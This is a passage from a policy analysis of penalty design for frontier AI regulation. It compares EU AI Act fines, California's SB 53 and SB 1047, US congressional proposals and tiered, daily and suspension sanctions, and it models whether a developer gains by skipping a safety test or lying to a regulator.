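Outside groups have pressed the Office to act early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind an open letter to the Commission, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". Washington has pushed in the opposite direction. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act in July, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

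### Action in California

No state has yet sued for a penalty under a frontier AI law. California is investigating OpenAI, but without the prospect of a penalty for late reporting, because the Hugging Face hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. California's Attorney General is also monitoring whether the wider industry complies with state law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). New York's Attorney General had served a subpoena on OpenAI in June on behalf of a coalition of 42 states, Harvey reports.

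A developer under investigation faces legal fees, lost management time and bad publicity, whatever the maximum penalty is. For a company about to sell shares to the public, the resulting losses could easily exceed $1 million. SB 53 may therefore deter more than its maximum penalty implies, but only for conduct that becomes public.

### Proposals for heavier penalties

In 2024, California's legislature passed a much heavier scheme, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047). The bill set the maximum penalty at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. This ceiling applied only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Because the bill mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, the maximum for a first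 violation was usually above $10 million.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting mainly that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. Eight members of Congress from California had also opposed it, and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in *Fortune* that it would punish developers for misuse they could not foresee. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* lists the larger penalties and the duty to prevent misuse by others in SB 1047 as the main differences between it and SB 53. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by the technology industry. After the Hugging Face hack, SB 1047's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, told Pho that the veto had been a mistake.

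Li's objection is strongest when the penalty depends on what a stranger does with the model. It is much weaker when the penalty is for skipping a test or hiding its result, because the developer controls both.

Several proposals in Congress use daily penalties. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft, would allow up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress Unveils 269-Page Great American AI Act* (2026). In September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed up to $250,000 per violation per day, Mills reports. A single violation that continued for a year could cost up to $365 million under the House draft and about $91 million under the Senate bill.

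Anthropic, which any such law would cover, has proposed penalties similar to the EU's. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for civil penalties that are based on global annual revenue and rise with repeated violations, and for legal authority to block dangerous releases. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed further legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. That charge applies more to the cost of audits and evaluators than to revenue-based penalties, which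 are smaller for smaller firms.

The heaviest sanctions are in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The bill would ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and pause advanced development until a new federal agency had written rules. It would impose a "corporate death penalty" on companies that break the pause or the ban, and up to 20 years in prison for individuals. The magazine *Reason* argued that the bill would criminalize AI that already exists.

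If superintelligence could destroy the company's own country, a sanction that no company can treat as a business expense makes sense. But the ban also covers systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level, so prosecutors and juries would have to judge how easy a modification would be. A prosecutor would be in a similar position to Braithwaite's broadcasting regulator, which could only take a station off the air, and would probably not dissolve a company over a borderline case. The bill would therefore need milder sanctions to deter such cases.

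### Turnover, training cost or a fixed sum

The table compares three ways of setting a penalty ceiling for three hypothetical developers. The first column of ceilings uses Article 101's formula, including its €15 million minimum, and the second uses SB 1047's 10%.

| Developer | Revenue | Training cost | 3% of revenue or €15m | 10% of training cost | Fixed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conglomerate | €300bn | €2bn | €9bn | €200m | €1m |
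| Independent developer | €20bn | €2bn | €600m | €200m | €1m |
| Laboratory with its first product | €50m | €500m | €15m | €50m | €1m |

Turnover is the best measure of what an established company can pay, and auditors already check it. But two developers with identical models can face maximum fines that differ by a factor of fifteen because one of them also sells advertising. Courts may see that as unfair in a minor case, as the Bonn court did when it cut 1&1's fine. Turnover is also a poor measure of what a laboratory that relies on investors' money can pay.

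A maximum penalty based on training cost is tied to the model in question and does not depend on sales. SB 1047 avoided arguments about a developer's accounts by valuing computing power at average market prices. But the amount of computing power a developer used is usually a trade secret, so the regulator would have to obtain it before calculating the maximum. Training cost is also a poor guide to danger. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) says that the computing power needed to train dangerous models may fall over time, in which case the maximum penalty would fall while the risk stayed the same.

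A fixed sum cannot surprise a court, but a legislature has to vote again whenever developers outgrow it.

A ceiling at the higher of 3% of revenue and 3% of annual research spending would fix the most obvious gap, the low maximum penalty for developers that spend heavily on research but earn little. A laboratory with €50 million in revenue and €2 billion in research spending would face a ceiling of €60 million instead of €15 million. Anthropic's framework already uses both measures, proposing that a law cover developers with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research and development spending. Regulators could check research spending against company accounts, although a company with many businesses might dispute how much of that spending went to AI.

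### Separate ceilings for different breaches

A law could replace the single maximum fine in Article 101 of the AI Act with a low maximum for missing paperwork, a higher one for an unsafe release, and the highest for false statements and blocking regulators' access. This order gives developers a reason to admit mistakes and assures judges that a late document cannot lead to a fine of billions. Article 99, which covers most other breaches of the Act, nearly reverses this order by setting its lowest maximum for misleading information.

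The objection to separate ceilings is that companies will dispute which category a violation falls into. If a developer never wrote up a worrying test, for example, its lawyers will call the violation missing paperwork while the regulator calls it concealment. A simple rule could settle many of these disputes in advance. For instance, a missing document could count as blocked access once the developer has ignored a formal request for it. Disputes over whether a release was "unsafe" would remain, but they would be just as hard to resolve under a single ceiling.

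### Guidelines, appeals and settlements

Published guidelines let a developer estimate roughly how large the fine for a breach will be. They may reduce appeals, although the evidence from EU cartel cases is weak, and they protect officials who fear that any fine will look arbitrary. The Commission has detailed guidelines for cartels but does not appear to have published any for Article 101 of the AI Act. Critics point out that a company can compare a predictable fine with its expected profit and decide to break the rules and pay. A regulator can limit this by publishing starting points and aggravating factors but not a fixed schedule of final fines, and by adding any profit from the breach to the fine.

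The EU requires a company to pay or guarantee a fine while it appeals. This removes most of the gain from delay but places some burden on small laboratories. After *Jarkesy*, Congress would struggle to copy this rule for conduct resembling fraud. A statute could instead add interest from the date of the agency's order, so that a company that loses at trial would gain nothing from the delay.

Settlement discounts are more useful in AI than in cartel cases because a quick agreement can change a model that people are still using. But they leave the law unclear, and the Commission's power to accept binding commitments under Article 93 makes this worse because the Commission can end a case without finding a breach. A discount of 10% to 20% seems enough, given how well 10% worked in cartel cases. The regulator could withhold it from developers that had lied.

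### Daily penalties, personal liability and suspension

Daily penalties suit breaches that continue until the developer acts, such as a missing document or a refusal to give access. Waiting gets more expensive, and each day's sum is small enough to defend in court. Daily penalties don't work against a false statement or an unsafe release that is already over, and the total can become absurdly large if a court takes years to decide whether the duty existed. A law can prevent this by capping the total or by letting a judge suspend the daily penalty during a serious legal dispute.

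The EU has let the AI Office impose daily penalties for only part of its work. The amendments of July 2026 allow inspections and daily penalties of up to 5% for AI systems that a company builds on its own model or into a very large platform (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). If the percentage refers to average daily worldwide turnover, as it does in the Digital Services Act, the maximum for Alphabet would be about €41 million a day. Article 101 contains no daily penalties for the models themselves. The Office could therefore impose daily penalties on a company over its chatbot, but not for refusing to let officials test the underlying model.

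Personal liability applies to the people who make the decisions, and a conviction or professional ban follows an executive to a new job. But defendants fight harder, as in Snyder's price-fixing cases. In an AI company, the wrong person may also be the easiest to blame. A safety researcher might sign the risk report, for example, while a senior executive decides to release the model early. If researchers fear prosecution, they may write less down, and the regulator will lose its best evidence. A narrower rule would make the chief executive certify the company's safety statements and punish only statements the executive knew were false.

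Suspension orders are the only sanction here that can stop a dangerous model from causing harm, but a regulator may hesitate to use them, just as American prosecutors hesitated to charge HSBC. The power would be more credible if it included smaller steps, such as disabling one capability, barring new customers or delaying the next release. The regulator also needs enough staff to judge a model before its release. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised an American proposal that would have the government test every frontier model without the power to block any, and would let developers release a model if the testers missed their deadline.

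### One violation under three schemes

A hypothetical developer with €20 billion in annual revenue has promised to test whether each new model can break into computer systems. To beat a rival, it releases a model without the test and earns an extra €30 million. The regulator later asks for the result during a routine check. The developer can admit that it skipped the test or invent a result.

The fixed scheme allows penalties of up to €1 million per violation and requires the regulator to sue. The second scheme has a single ceiling of 3%, or €600 million, and lets the developer withhold payment until its appeal ends. The tiered scheme allows up to 2% (€400 million) for an unsafe release and 4% (€800 million) for a false answer. It also has published guidelines and a 20% settlement discount for developers that admit the breach, and it requires payment during appeal. Every other figure below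 is an assumption, including a 25% chance that the regulator discovers a lie.

| | Fixed €1m | Single 3% ceiling | Tiered scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for the skipped test | €1m | €100m | €100m |
| Extra penalty for a false answer | €1m | €100m | €400m |
| Chance of a penalty once the regulator knows | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Contest rate | 10% | 80% | 50%, or 90% after a false answer |
| Average reduction if contested | 30% | 35% | 25% |
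| Delay before payment | 2 years | 4 years if contested | none |
| **Expected penalty if it admits** | €0.4m | €19m | €39m |
| **Expected penalty if it lies** | €0.2m | €9m | €48m |

Under the single 3% ceiling, a developer that accepts the €100 million fine pays it at once. A developer that contests it pays an average of €65 million four years later, worth about €53 million today at 5% interest. If 80% of developers contest, the average fine is worth about €63 million today, and a 30% chance of being fined makes the expected penalty €19 million. If developers had to pay during the appeal, as EU law requires, the expected penalty would be €22 million.

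The fixed scheme's expected penalty of €0.4 million is tiny compared with a €30 million gain. Even a very hesitant regulator would do better with the 3% ceiling, because the expected penalty would fall below €0.4 million only if the regulator penalized fewer than one in 140 known violations. But a high ceiling achieves little if fines are set far below it. The Commission's 2025 fine on Apple was 1.4% of the maximum. The same share here would be about €8 million, which would reduce the expected penalty to €1.6 million.

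Only the tiered scheme makes the violation unprofitable and leaves the developer better off telling the truth. This result depends heavily on the chance that the regulator acts. If that chance were 30%, as it is under the single ceiling, the expected penalty for a developer that admits the breach would fall to €23 million, and skipping the test would be profitable again.

The power to suspend a model can make lying about a breach cheaper than admitting it. Suppose the regulator can take the model offline until the developer has run the test, which takes three weeks, and the developer loses €3 million a day in profit during that time. If the regulator has a 50% chance of issuing the order once it knows of the breach, the order adds about €32 million to the expected cost of admitting, more than the whole gain from skipping the test. It adds only about €8 million to the expected cost of lying,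 because the regulator will probably never find out. Under the fixed scheme the developer would lie. Under the tiered scheme lying would also become cheaper, at about €56 million against €70 million for admitting. To make admitting the breach cheaper again, the regulator would have to raise the extra penalty for a false answer from €400 million to about €550 million, which the 4% ceiling allows.
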